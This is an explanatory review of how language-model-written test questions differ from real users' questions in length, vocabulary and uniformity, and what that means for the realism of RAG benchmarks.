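# Long and technical questions written by language models, and what they do to the realism of benchmarks

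## What is a model-written test question, and when is a test realistic?

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that people use to judge how well an AI system does some job. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a "phenomenon" of interest. In one of its examples, the phenomenon is the ability to reason through several steps of mathematics, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether each answer matches exactly. The questions in any benchmark are a sample of the thousands its makers could have used, and a score is useful to the extent that the sample resembles the questions they care about.

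People can write such questions by hand or take them from exams, but language models now write many of them. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks published at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences and found that 31.2% used material generated by a language model. *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (Filice, Karnin and colleagues, 2025) calls generating questions with a model the most common approach for companies that test a product on their own documents and have no log of users' questions.

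Teams use model-written questions mostly because they want to test an assistant before launch, when they have the documents but no users yet. According to *Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings* (Filice, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), the ideal test set would be a large number of real questions from a log, with answers by experts. To test a chatbot for students at Warsaw University of Technology, Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, ran a survey that collected 322 questions from 89 people. Google's NotebookLM (since renamed Gemini Notebook) produced 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents at almost no cost. Filice and colleagues warn that users might never ask such generated questions, for instance because they contain too many technical terms.

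### From a document to a scored answer

Most of the evidence on this risk comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a document collection and a language model answers from what the search found. Suppose a city council puts a RAG system on its website, and a resident types "got a new car what about my permit". The search component, or retriever, compares the question with passages from the site and picks out the few closest matches. The system puts those passages and the question into a prompt, and the language model writes a reply. With the right passage in the prompt, the reply will probably be that the permit covers only the old car and that the resident has 14 days to request a change. If the retriever instead picks passages on permits for people who have just moved in, even an excellent language model will give the wrong advice. *Can we Evaluate RAGs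 with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested a basic system that split the documents into overlapping pieces of 1,000 words and whose retriever passed on at most five of them.

To build a benchmark for a system like this, a team usually works through five steps.

1. Sample a document. Van Elburg and colleagues mostly drew 20 at random from each collection. *LiveRAG*, a benchmark built on ordinary web pages, needed more care: *LiveRAG* (2025) describes how a model first drew up a list of topics and subtopics to steer the sampling, and how a model also scored pages for toxic and sexual content so that the builders could drop the worst.
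2. Show the document to a language model (the generating model) and ask for a question that the document answers, plus the answer. Van Elburg and colleagues asked for five questions per document in most collections, which gave them 100 for each. If the prompt gives no hint of who is asking or in what style, this is unguided generation.
3. Filter out bad pairs. The filter in *RARE* (2026), a framework for testing search over collections of very similar documents, rejects any question that makes no sense without its source, such as one about effects "mentioned in the second sentence". What survives is self-contained. In *DRAGOn* (2025), a model rates each pair on eight criteria, among them clarity, naturalness and the correctness of the answer. Another tool, ARES, keeps a question only if a search with that question leads back to the passage it came from.
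4. Put the surviving questions to the systems under test, which have to find the source for themselves.
5. Score the results. For the retriever, the scorer checks whether the source document turned up and how high. For the written answer, the scorer compares it with the reference answer, by counting shared words, by measuring similarity of meaning, or by asking another language model to judge.

The answer key takes no extra work, because the team knows which document each question came from. Someone has to work out which document answers a real user's question, and sometimes none does. Kucia and Gawlik could not match 157 of their 322 student questions to any single page.

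### Correctness, difficulty, diversity and realism

The council's passage might say that a resident permit is valid for one vehicle, and that on a change of vehicle the holder must submit a variation request within 14 days or the permit lapses. A generating model might turn this into "Within how many days of a change of vehicle must the holder of a resident parking permit submit a variation request to prevent the permit from lapsing?", whereas the resident writes "got a new car what about my permit".

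The polished version is correct, meaning that its reference answer (14 days) is right and the document supports it. It can also be suitably difficult. Difficulty is how often systems get a question wrong, and if the council sets other deadlines for business and visitor permits, a weak retriever will often return the wrong one. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government bodies that work on AI testing, advises evaluators to check the difficulty range, since benchmarks that are too easy or too hard are no use for comparing models.

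The diversity of a question set is how much its questions differ from one another. The polished question, whose answer is a number, is part of a diverse set if the other questions deal with fines, refunds and loading bays, and some of them require an explanation.

It still fails on realism, which is how closely a question set matches, in wording and content, what the intended users ask. A resident who has just bought a car doesn't know that the council's term is "variation request" and has no particular reason to suspect a deadline. Anyone who could phrase the question that way has already read most of the answer. NAAIMES discusses this under external validity, the extent to which test results carry over to real conditions, and states that a test of a product for customers should resemble real use in how prompts are laid out, how users interact with the system and how complex the tasks are.

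Realism depends on who the users are. A clerk in the permit office might well ask the polished question, so a benchmark for an internal staff tool could reasonably be full of questions like it. Realism is also a matter of degree. A few such questions among many vague ones would not harm a public benchmark, since some residents do read the rules first.

The usual quality checks do not detect unrealistic questions. In their enterprise paper, Filice and colleagues had a strong model score generated questions for fluency, clarity, conciseness, relevance to the document, consistency with it, and answerability. Unguided questions about coronavirus research scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on all six, yet the team judged many questions generated this way too different from the human-written ones. None of the six measures compares a question with anything a user wrote. In an earlier paper, the team had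 counted realism as part of the quality of a question ("fidelity") but set quality aside on the grounds that strong models write very good text. Strong models do write fluently, but that is weak evidence that their questions resemble what users type.

A more diverse set of questions is not necessarily more realistic, either. In the enterprise paper, DeepEval, a commercial tool that rewrites its questions to make them more varied, scored best on some measures of varied vocabulary. Filice and colleagues read its questions and found them wordy and full of technical terms, which raises such scores. Real questions can also be quite repetitive. Among the student questions that Kucia and Gawlik could match to a page, the academic calendar accounted for 25.3%, and the top three sources for 44.4%. In the generated set, its own top three sources accounted for 15.1%, so a set that copied the students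 faithfully would have been less diverse.

### Absolute scores and rankings

Teams use benchmark results to forecast how well a system will perform and to compare systems. A team might launch an assistant because it answers 85% of test questions correctly, or buy system A because it beats system B. An unrealistic benchmark can make the forecast wrong while the comparison stays right, or make both wrong. The following example uses three invented systems and gives the percentage of questions each answers correctly on a real set and on two model-written sets.

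| System | Real questions | Model-written set 1 | Model-written set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 85 | 80 |
| B | 52 | 80 | 85 |
| C | 45 | 72 | 72 |

Set 1 overstates every system's performance by at least 25 points but ranks the three correctly. Set 2 overstates their performance by at least 20 points and also ranks the wrong system first.

Rank correlation measures this agreement on a scale from -1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (the same order). Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of systems that both tests put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Three systems make three pairs. Set 1 agrees with the real questions on all three, so tau is 1. Set 2 agrees on two and disagrees on one, so tau is (2 - 1)/3, or about 0.33. Spearman's rho is 1 - 6Σd²/(n(n² - 1)), where n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a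 system's two ranks. For set 2, rho is 0.5. The two measures give different values for the same swap, so a tau from one study and a rho from another are not directly comparable.

With only three systems, tau can take just four values, so a single swap changes it a lot. Because Van Elburg and colleagues compared at most five systems at a time, they did not test their correlations for statistical significance. Larger comparisons are more informative. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) reports a tau of 0.8151 between the rankings of search systems on real and model-written queries. Ignoring ties, that means about nine in a hundred pairs of systems changed order. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) studied queries from the same source, a 2023 search-engine evaluation, and concluded that bias from model-generated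 test data may affect absolute scores considerably and comparisons between systems less.

Two search scores recur in this literature, Recall@10 and nDCG@10. Recall@10 is the share of all relevant documents that appear in the first ten results, so it is 0.75 if three of four relevant documents appear there. Kucia and Gawlik use Hit@5, the share of questions whose source appears in the first five results, which is the same as Recall@5 when each question has one source. Recall@10 is the same whether a relevant document comes first or tenth, but nDCG@10 also depends on its position. To calculate nDCG@10, divide each relevant document's value by the base-2 logarithm of one more than its position, add up the results for the first ten positions, and divide the sum by the highest sum possible. With one relevant document, nDCG@10 is 1 if it comes first, 0.5 if third and about 0.29 if tenth.

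A bigger benchmark gives a more precise score but not a more realistic test. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions, and gives statistical methods for estimating each. If one model wrote every question from one prompt, that wider universe is only the questions the model would write from that prompt, so a narrow margin of error doesn't show how well a tested model would answer the city's residents.

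### Real questions and commissioned questions

To show that model-written questions are unrealistic, a study must compare them with human questions, and researchers have used two very different kinds. A real user question comes from a search or chat log, where somebody typed it because they wanted the answer. A commissioned question is one that a person wrote for a dataset, on request or for pay.

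The best-known source of the first kind is *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of real queries to Google's search engine. A typical entry is "can you make and receive calls in airplane mode". The team kept only queries of eight words or more, because it wanted harder material, and then only those that fitted certain grammatical patterns. Comparing the length of a model's questions with this dataset will therefore tend to understate how much longer they are than ordinary searches.

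The standard example of the second kind is *SQuAD* (2016), for which crowdworkers earned $9 an hour writing up to five questions on each paragraph they read. The instructions encouraged them to use their own words, and the interface blocked copying and pasting. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, the workers often borrowed part of the paragraph anyway. Commissioned questions like these share something with model-written ones, since in both cases the writer had the answer in view.

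Commissioned questions can also come from people who have not seen the answer. In *TyDi QA*, Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) showed writers only the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked for questions that they wanted answered and that the snippet did not answer. A line about apples might prompt someone to ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. Clark and colleagues argue that questions written this way leave more unstated ("What is sugar made from?" could be about chemistry or about plants) and are less likely to share words with the text that answers them.

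Several of the human baselines in this field fall between the two kinds. Kucia and Gawlik's students wrote their questions for a survey, so the questions were commissioned, but they were about things the students had recently needed to know, and they are often as short as "Session end date?". One of van Elburg and colleagues' sets consists of real queries to a company's internal assistant, but an expert removed those that were not "relevant and sensible", which may well have included some of the vaguest. The human questions in Filice and colleagues' comparison come from *COVID-QA* (Möller, Reina and colleagues, 2020), for which 15 volunteers, all with at least a master's degree in biomedical sciences, marked answers in scientific articles and then wrote a question to fit each one. The volunteers, like the model, had read the article, so that cannot be the only reason if the model's questions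 look long and over-detailed next to theirs.

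## Do models left to themselves write longer and more technical questions than people?

The claim that they do comes from Filice, Karnin and colleagues (2025). In *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana*, they report that most questions in a random sample written by a model without guidance were very specific, relatively long and full of sophisticated terms. They attribute this to an inherent bias of the language model. Long questions can consist entirely of everyday words, however, and a short one such as "What is RANBP2?" can mean nothing to most people. The related complaint that a model keeps writing the same kind of question is a separate issue. The evidence that models write longer questions is fairly good when the comparison is with people who wanted an answer, but mixed when it is with people who wrote questions to order. The evidence that models use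 more technical terms is thin.

### Length

Filice and colleagues took 147 scientific articles on coronaviruses, about which the COVID-QA volunteers had written 2,019 questions. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, write as many questions about each article as the volunteers had. Their prompt asked the model to play a user with no access to the articles, but didn't describe that user or how they wrote. Only the article changed between requests.

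They printed ten random questions from each set. By a simple word count, the unguided questions average 16.5 words and range from 9 to 24, while the human ones average 7.9 and range from 3 to 14. The samples are small, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be luck (a t-test on the counts gives a t of about 5). Some of the extra length comes from combining two questions into one, as in "What is the mortality rate for MERS and how does it compare to SARS?" Four of the ten unguided questions are double questions like this, and none of the human ones are. The team also ran two question-writing tools, DeepEval and Know Your RAG, on the same model without control over style. By the same count, their questions average 17.5 and 14.1 words, respectively.

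The volunteers were not users, so this comparison can't show how far the model's questions are from real traffic. The best-known data on that come from TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems, whose 2023 Deep Learning track used 51 real queries and 31 model-written ones. Rahmani and colleagues plotted the lengths and reported that real queries tend to be shorter. They gave no averages, but their table of frequent words allows an estimate. "What" occurs 21 times in the real queries and makes up 7.14% of their words, so they contain about 294 words in all, or about 5.8 per query. "The" occurs 15 times in the model-written queries and makes up 5.62% of their words, so they contain about 267 words, or about 8.6 each.

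In these derived figures, the model-written queries are about one and a half times as long as the real ones, a smaller gap than in the coronavirus sample. GPT-4 wrote 18 of the model-written queries and T5, a much older and smaller model, wrote 13, so the average is weak evidence about GPT-4 alone.

The gap is wider in the university study. The students' questions averaged 6.8 words (median 6), while those from Google's NotebookLM averaged 15.7 (median 15). Kucia and Gawlik report a Cliff's delta of 0.917, which means that a random generated question would be longer than a random student question about 96 times in 100, counting ties as half. They used NotebookLM's default interface, as a practitioner in a hurry would, so the study is one of the closer matches to unguided generation. A typical generated question was "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next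 semester?"

Two studies from 2026 compare queries written by newer models with live search traffic. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) uses the search log of the Danish national encyclopedia. A thousand real queries averaged 7.0 words, and a thousand that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote from the encyclopedia's articles averaged 21.5. Two thirds of the GPT-5.2 queries had 16 words or more, against 6.6% of the real ones. Real users also wrote complete sentences less often: 21.0% of their queries were well formed, against 65.3% of the model's, and 29.8% contained a question mark, against 85.5%.

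However, GPT-5.2 wrote these queries from a long prompt that required self-contained questions, assigned each one a style and a structure, and included real queries as examples. Some of those instructions may have added words. One query about impressionism, for instance, starts with a request for a yes or no and a short justification. The 21.5-word figure is therefore poor evidence of what GPT-5.2 does by default, but it does show that a model can write queries three times as long as real ones even with real examples in its prompt.

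*Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative comparison, because it compares the same model-written queries with three kinds of human ones. It looks at searches on Autotrader UK, an online car marketplace. Six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received sets of search conditions (a make, a top price, a mileage limit) and wrote the query a shopper might type for each. Their 118,098 queries averaged 17.6 words.

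Live queries on the site averaged 4.8 words, with a median of 3. Typical entries were "Mitsubishi outlander" and "BMW 330i", and 47.3% had two words or fewer, compared with 0.9% of the model-written queries. The team also asked nine annotators to write queries. The annotators averaged 9.5 words when they made up their own searches and 15.0, mostly in the first person, when they wrote for an imaginary buyer described on a card. The length of human queries thus depended on how the researchers obtained them, and the model-written queries were only slightly longer than those written for imaginary buyers.

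The 17.6 figure also needs care because it pools nine prompts, only one of which was plain. Prompts that gave the model a personality added 3.4 words on average, while others asked for bare keywords and shortened the result. The model-written queries also contained more search conditions, 5.96 each against 3.17 in the commissioned ones. That is about 3.0 words per condition for the models and 4.5 for the annotators, so the models were, if anything, terser. These factors fall far short of explaining the gap with live traffic, but the word counts per condition are evidence against the idea that models pad whatever they are given.

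### Studies where the gap vanishes or reverses

The largest direct test of unguided generation found no clear difference in average length between models' and people's questions. In *Can LLMs Ask Good Questions?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave four models 256 Wikipedia paragraphs and asked for four self-contained questions about each, with no other guidance. They compared the resulting 1,024 questions per model with human questions from HotpotQA and TriviaQA. Crowdworkers wrote the HotpotQA questions from several Wikipedia paragraphs at once, and trivia enthusiasts wrote the TriviaQA questions before anyone looked for a supporting text.

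Three of the four models wrote questions with an average length between those of the human-written questions in TriviaQA (14.0 words, standard deviation 6.5) and HotpotQA (18.0, standard deviation 10.0). OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 16.7 words (standard deviation 4.0), Claude 3.7 Sonnet 15.3 and DeepSeek-V3 17.6. The average for Meta's Llama 3.3 is unclear, since Zhang and colleagues give 23.6 words in the main text and 18.5 in an appendix for what should be the same prompt. At 23.6 words, Llama's questions would be clearly longer than those in either human dataset, but at 18.5 they would be about as long as HotpotQA's. Two paraphrases of the prompt changed each model's average by less than two words. All four models wrote slightly shorter questions when the paraphrase left out the request for self-contained questions, by 1.1 to 1.6 words if the appendix figure for Llama is right.

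This is solid evidence against the general claim that models write longer questions than people. Its weakness is that the people were writing HotpotQA and trivia questions, not looking anything up. Both kinds of question tend to be long, because HotpotQA questions must combine facts from more than one paragraph and good trivia questions often include several clues.

People wrote much longer questions than a model did for CondaQA, a dataset that tests whether models understand negation. The crowdworkers had to ask about something that follows from a negated statement in a passage. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write a new version of the dataset from the same kind of passages. The human questions averaged 27.17 words and the generated ones 18.35. Questions of more than 20 words made up 67.68% of the human set and 26.3%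 of the generated set.

Gill and colleagues guided the model closely. They revised their prompt over several rounds, led the model through the task in steps, had it write eight questions per passage, and kept the first that passed a series of filters. The filters may well have favoured simpler questions. So CondaQA doesn't show that a model left alone would write shorter questions than crowdworkers, though it does show that people write very long questions when the task calls for them.

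The table shows the averages side by side, ordered by their ratio. The figures for Filice and colleagues come from ten questions per side, and those for Rahmani and colleagues are the derived ones. The row labels give the human baseline.

| Study | Who wrote the human questions | Model, words | People, words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventirozos and colleagues | Live users of a car site | 17.6 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
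| Hussain and Nielbo | Live users of an encyclopedia | 21.5 | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| Kucia and Gawlik | Students answering a survey | 15.7 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| Filice and colleagues | Biomedical volunteers | 16.5 | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| Ventirozos and colleagues | Annotators, own search | 17.6 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| Rahmani and colleagues | Real search users | 8.6 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues (GPT-4o) | Trivia enthusiasts | 16.7 | 14.0 | 1.2 |
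| Ventirozos and colleagues | Annotators, scenario card | 17.6 | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues (GPT-4o) | Crowdworkers, HotpotQA | 16.7 | 18.0 | 0.9 |
| Gill and colleagues | Crowdworkers, CondaQA | 18.4 | 27.2 | 0.7 |

Question length varies more in the column for people, from 4.8 to 27.2 words. Apart from the short TREC queries, the models' questions stay between about 16 and 22 words, whatever the subject. Much of the disagreement between studies therefore comes from which people they compare the model with.

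### Technical vocabulary

Support for the claim about technical terms is weaker, because researchers have mostly described the vocabulary rather than counted it. Filice and colleagues highlighted the sophisticated terms in their printed sample, and the unguided questions contain many, such as "lymphocytic choriomeningitis" and "pathogenic arenaviruses". But the human questions, written by people with biomedical degrees, are also technical. Four of the ten use a term that most readers would have to look up: HFRS, PUUV and SNV, RANBP2, and alveolar macrophages. By the same loose standard, the unguided list has about as many, so this sample alone gives little support to the claim that the model was more technical than the volunteers.

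The two lists do differ in how they handle such terms. The model writes "the protein Prohibitin (PHB)", which tells the reader what kind of thing Prohibitin is and how to abbreviate it, while the volunteers ask about PUUV and SNV without explaining either. The model's questions read more like a textbook, and this explicitness may be part of why they seem technical.

Real users are also sometimes precise. The car shoppers in the study by Ventirozos and colleagues typed exact model codes and trade abbreviations like "LHD", for left-hand drive. In earlier tests with the site, shoppers had also described cars as reliable, cheap or decent, which match none of the site's search fields. Under the plain prompt, the models' queries contained 60.9% of the thousand most frequent content words in live traffic. The vocabularies therefore differed, but this figure doesn't show that the missing words were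 the simpler ones.

Readability formulas give a rough measure of difficulty, and some of the best data on them come from competency questions, a specialised kind used in building ontologies. An ontology is a formal description of the concepts in a field and how they relate, and engineers start by listing the competency questions it must be able to answer. *A Comparative Study of Competency Question Elicitation Methods from Ontology Requirements* (2025) compared questions that people wrote by hand with ones from fixed patterns and from models. The handwritten questions were the easiest to read. The pattern-based ones were slightly harder, at a US school grade of about 7.7, and the model-written ones were markedly harder, at a level between late secondary school and early university. GPT and Gemini also used more elaborate phrasing and grammar than the people did.

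A follow-up shows how much this depends on the model and the subject. In *Characterising LLM-Generated Competency Questions*, Alharbi, Tamma and colleagues (2026) gave five models the requirements for five projects and a minimal instruction to generate competency questions, with no examples. For a project on music metadata, Gemini 2.5 Pro's questions were at grade 8.0 and those of Kimi K2, a large open model, at 15.1. Kimi K2's questions dropped to 9.3 for a tool that recommends national parks and rose to 16.2 for one on treating depression. On the music project, Gemini averaged 85.5 characters per question, while Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, averaged 229.5. The study had no human baseline, so it can't show whether any of the models wrote harder questions than people would have. But the variation makes it risky to generalise about the bias of language models from one model and one topic.

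These grades also mix vocabulary with length. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, which produced them, is

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A question is normally one sentence, so each extra word raises its grade by 0.39, even if all the words are easy. A difference of 8.6 words, as in the coronavirus sample, would add about 3.4 grades by itself. Alharbi and colleagues also report the Dale-Chall index, which depends mainly on the share of words outside a list of 3,000 familiar ones and is less sensitive to length. Dale-Chall scores vary less, from 9.3 for Gemini on music metadata to 14.1 for Kimi K2 on depression. Alharbi and colleagues caution that both formulas were meant for continuous prose, and they use the scores only for comparison.

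### Uniformity

The questions in a set can be uniform in opening words, length, answer type or topic, and the findings differ for each.

Models repeated the same question openings no more than the volunteers did. Filice and colleagues labelled the first five words of each question by part of speech, so that "What are the main symptoms" and "What are the typical symptoms" count as one pattern. The three most common patterns covered 15.9% of the unguided questions and 16.7% of the human ones. The most common pattern alone covered 9.0% and 9.9%, respectively. The team did not take the human figure as a target because the volunteers were writing questions for a dataset, not using a system.

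Other measures on the same articles did show more repetition in the unguided set, where 92.0% of questions shared a run of four words with another question, compared with 36.5% of the human questions. Part of the difference is again due to length, because a 16-word question contains 13 such runs and an 8-word question only 5. Both sets also averaged almost 14 questions per article, which makes repetition more likely in each.

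The team ran the same comparison on Wikipedia passages, with real Google queries from Natural Questions as the human baseline, and the results were less clear. A repeated four-word run appeared in 53.3% of the model's questions and 35.7% of the human ones. Yet the human questions compressed slightly better (by a factor of 2.78 against 2.67), so by this measure they were more repetitive. The model's questions were closer to one another in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.068 against 0.016. A difference in topics can't explain this, because both sets covered the same passages.

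The results are most consistent for length, which varies less in model-written questions than in human ones. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the standard deviation of question length was 24% of the average for GPT-4o, compared with 46% for TriviaQA and 56% for HotpotQA. The other models were similar, and GPT-4o's questions were nearly the same length whether they asked for a fact or an explanation. Averages can hide this difference. Real queries in the Danish log ranged from one word (8.8% of them) to 16 or more. When Hussain and Nielbo had an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, cut the GPT-5.2 queries down to keywords, the average fell to 6.5 words, close to the real 7.0, but only 0.2% of the shortened queries were a single word and only 0.5% had 16 words or more.

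Models also write different types of question from people. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to help sort all their questions into ten types. Questions that call for a description or an explanation made up between 27.1% (Llama) and 44.7% (DeepSeek) of the model-written ones, but only 1.5% of HotpotQA and 3.0% of TriviaQA. Questions about who someone was or who did something made up 34% to 40% of the human sets and 9% to 15% of the model-written ones. The pattern held under all three wordings of the prompt. It also led to longer answers. Even after the team shortened each model answer as far as possible without lowering its score, the answers averaged 7 to 14 words, compared with about 2 for the human datasets' reference answers. Part of that difference comes from the choice of datasets, because question-answering datasets of this kind usually call for a name or a date.

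People repeat topics more than models do. The crowdworkers behind HotpotQA drew mostly on the beginning of a passage, while the models' questions covered it fairly evenly, with a slight drop at both ends. About a quarter of the generated questions could not be answered properly without the passage, a higher share than for HotpotQA, which suggests that the models often picked out obscure details. The university students' questions clustered on a few subjects as well as a few pages. Kucia and Gawlik report that class schedules made up 27.0% of the students' questions and 8.3% of the generated ones, and that the generator wrote none about the academic calendar.

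The car marketplace is the only case with an overall measure that compares models' queries with both real users' queries and commissioned ones. Ventirozos and colleagues converted every query into a vector that represents its meaning and estimated how tightly each set of vectors clusters. A higher score means a tighter cluster. Live traffic scored 2,407, the two commissioned sets scored 3,116 and 3,323, and the models' queries under the plain prompt scored 3,869, the highest of all nine prompts. The commissioned queries fell between the real users' queries and the models', as they did on length.

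### What holds across the studies

The models wrote more than people who wanted an answer in all four comparisons. This held for car shoppers, encyclopedia readers, TREC searchers and students, and for models from T5 to Claude Opus 4.6, so the gap has not obviously closed as models have improved. None of the four studies cleanly compares unguided generation with a log of real questions. The encyclopedia prompt was elaborate, the car study pooled nine prompts, some of the TREC queries came from an outdated model, and the students were filling in a survey. Filice and colleagues had unguided questions and real Google queries about the same passages, but they reported only measures of diversity for them. The confounds differ from study to study, however, so it is unlikely that they alone made the models write 1.5 to 3.7 times as much as people in all four.

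Whether models write longer questions than people commissioned to write them depends on which people they are compared with. The models' questions were about twice as long as those of the biomedical volunteers, about the same length as those of the HotpotQA crowdworkers, and a third shorter than those of the CondaQA crowdworkers.

The most reliable finding is probably that generated questions vary little in length, since this holds even where models and people write questions of similar average length. Most of the models wrote full questions of roughly 16 to 18 words for virology, university rules and Wikipedia alike. A team whose users write questions that long has little to correct on length, but if the median query in a search box is three words, nearly every generated question will be too long.

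## Why do models write questions this way?

At least five things could push a model towards long, formal and uniform questions, and several can act at once.

1. **The request.** Prompts ask for questions that are self-contained, unambiguous or difficult, and each demand adds words.
2. **The document.** The generating model has a text in its prompt and reuses that text's terms.
3. **Assistant training.** Developers train models to write complete, polite, structured answers, and the habit persists when a model writes as a user.
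4. **Typicality.** Models tend to return the most typical response to a prompt, so one prompt used many times yields similar questions.
5. **No effort and no ignorance.** People type as little as they can get away with, and they ask because they don't know something. Neither applies to a model with the document in front of it.

Researchers have run experiments on the request, assistant training and typicality, though mostly with text other than test questions. Examples support the role of the document, but no experiment seems to have isolated it. Effort and ignorance are a plausible explanation that is almost untested.

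### What the prompt asks for

Benchmark builders have good reasons for their demands. A scorer needs each question to have one right answer, and a question that makes sense only alongside its source can't be used to test search. The table starts with the resident's question from the parking example and adds the demands one at a time.

| Demand added | Question | Words |
|---|---|---|
| None | got a new car what about my permit | 8 |
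| Complete sentence | What happens to my permit if I get a new car? | 11 |
| Self-contained | What happens to a resident parking permit when the holder gets a new car? | 14 |
| One checkable answer | Within how many days of getting a new car must the holder of a resident parking permit tell the council? | 20 |
| Expert level | Within how many days of a change of vehicle must the holder of a resident parking permit submit a variation request to prevent the permit from lapsing? | 27 |

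Requiring one checkable answer also changes the content of the question. The resident wanted to know what to do, but the answer is now a number of days.

In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) used a prompt with most of these demands. They asked for a difficult question that would probe an expert's understanding, with all the detail needed to make it unambiguous. Most models wrote longer questions than people had written for the same texts. The researchers attribute this to the demand for detail. But in nearly all their datasets, a model had already rewritten the human questions to stand alone, so the need to stand alone can't fully explain why the models' questions were still longer. Some models also wrote far longer questions than others under the same prompt.

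In one of those rewrites, the model added more detail than the question needed. The human question, about a passage on Super Bowl 50, was "What day was the game played on?" "On what day was Super Bowl 50 played?" would have identified the game with one extra word. The model's version names the stadium, the city and the state, and has 17 words instead of 7. Another question, which already mentioned Super Bowl 50, grew only from 13 words to 14.

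The most direct test of a single demand found a small effect. When Zhang and colleagues didn't ask models for self-contained questions, the questions were less than two words shorter on average. This may understate the effect, since a model can write self-contained questions without being asked. Even in their unguided prompt, Filice and colleagues told the model that readers would see each question independently and without the documents, so some of the length that they attribute to an inherent bias may come from the prompt.

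How a model is set up seems to affect the length of its questions more easily than their vocabulary. *AGENT-CQ* (2024) studies clarifying questions, which a search assistant asks when a query is unclear. Questions written by people averaged 9.71 words and a fifth-grade reading level, while those from one GPT set-up averaged 23.53 words and a college reading level. Questions from a baseline GPT set-up were close to the human length but still harder to read.

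### What the document supplies

A model can turn a sentence into a question by removing the answer. In the benchmark by Majurski and Matuszek, one source text has a sentence about how French naval deployments in 1757 successfully defended the fortress of Louisbourg. Llama 3.3 made this a question about the year and kept the rest of the sentence, even the phrase "securing the seaward approaches to Quebec". Of the question's 24 words, 20 follow the source almost exactly.

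Search-based filters like the one in ARES probably strengthen the effect, since they favour questions that share words with the source.

*LLMs in the Classroom* (2025) offers weak support. Quiz questions that an instructor wrote with ChatGPT's help were more similar to the course textbook than the instructor's own questions were (0.21 against 0.14). However, the instructor used only questions that passed two rounds of checks, and those checks may have favoured questions close to the book.

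People also write more when they have material to write from, as the annotators in the car study did when they worked from a card. But the biomedical volunteers had whole articles in front of them and still wrote short questions, so having a document does not always lead to long ones.

A clean test would give one model the same request with and without the document. Filice and colleagues didn't run their tool without a document. The tool has a setting that asks for wording unlike the document's, but they switched it on and off only together with other style settings, so its separate effect is unknown. A clean test would also need to distinguish terms that are merely rare from answer-side concepts, which an asker would normally learn only by finding the answer. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026) sets out to trace these concepts.

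### What assistant training rewards

A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on instructions and human preferences. Typically, people choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If reward models give higher scores to technical or long answers, assistants will tend to write more of them, and could start to write questions the same way.

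*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. One pair compared a plain statement that exercise helps with blood pressure and weight with a version that used the terms "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". On the jargon pairs, the reward models disagreed with the majority of three human judges more than half the time, and they chose the jargon more often than people did. The training data may be part of the reason. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. This preference is slight, and it applies to answers, where technical terms are often useful, rather than questions. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that preferred answers also tend to be longer and that training on them greatly amplifies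 this tendency.

Comparing a base model with its assistant version tests this explanation more directly. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) made this comparison for Llama 3 and found that instruction tuning moved its grammar further from human writing. Instruction-tuned models used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs, like "transmission") at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025), models continued texts by people, and most shifted towards explicit reference, which names things ("a resident parking permit") instead of relying on the situation ("my permit"). Instructions only partly prevent such changes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models that were supposed to make minimal edits to people's essays still cut pronouns by 31% to 56%.

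These studies measured prose, and the evidence on users' messages is more mixed. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models to write the user's side of real ChatGPT conversations, starting from either a base model or its assistant version. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On user messages from a different dataset, the 8-billion-parameter model that started as an assistant scored 27.25, while the one that started as a base model scored 14.92, or 7.42 when it also received a summary of the user's goal. This fits the idea that assistant training moves a model away from how users write.

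Without the extra training, however, the order reversed. The base version of the same model had a perplexity of 98.29 on real users' messages, while the assistant version had 26.19. This may be largely because base models have little or no experience of the chat format. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a base model would write like a user if developers left it alone.

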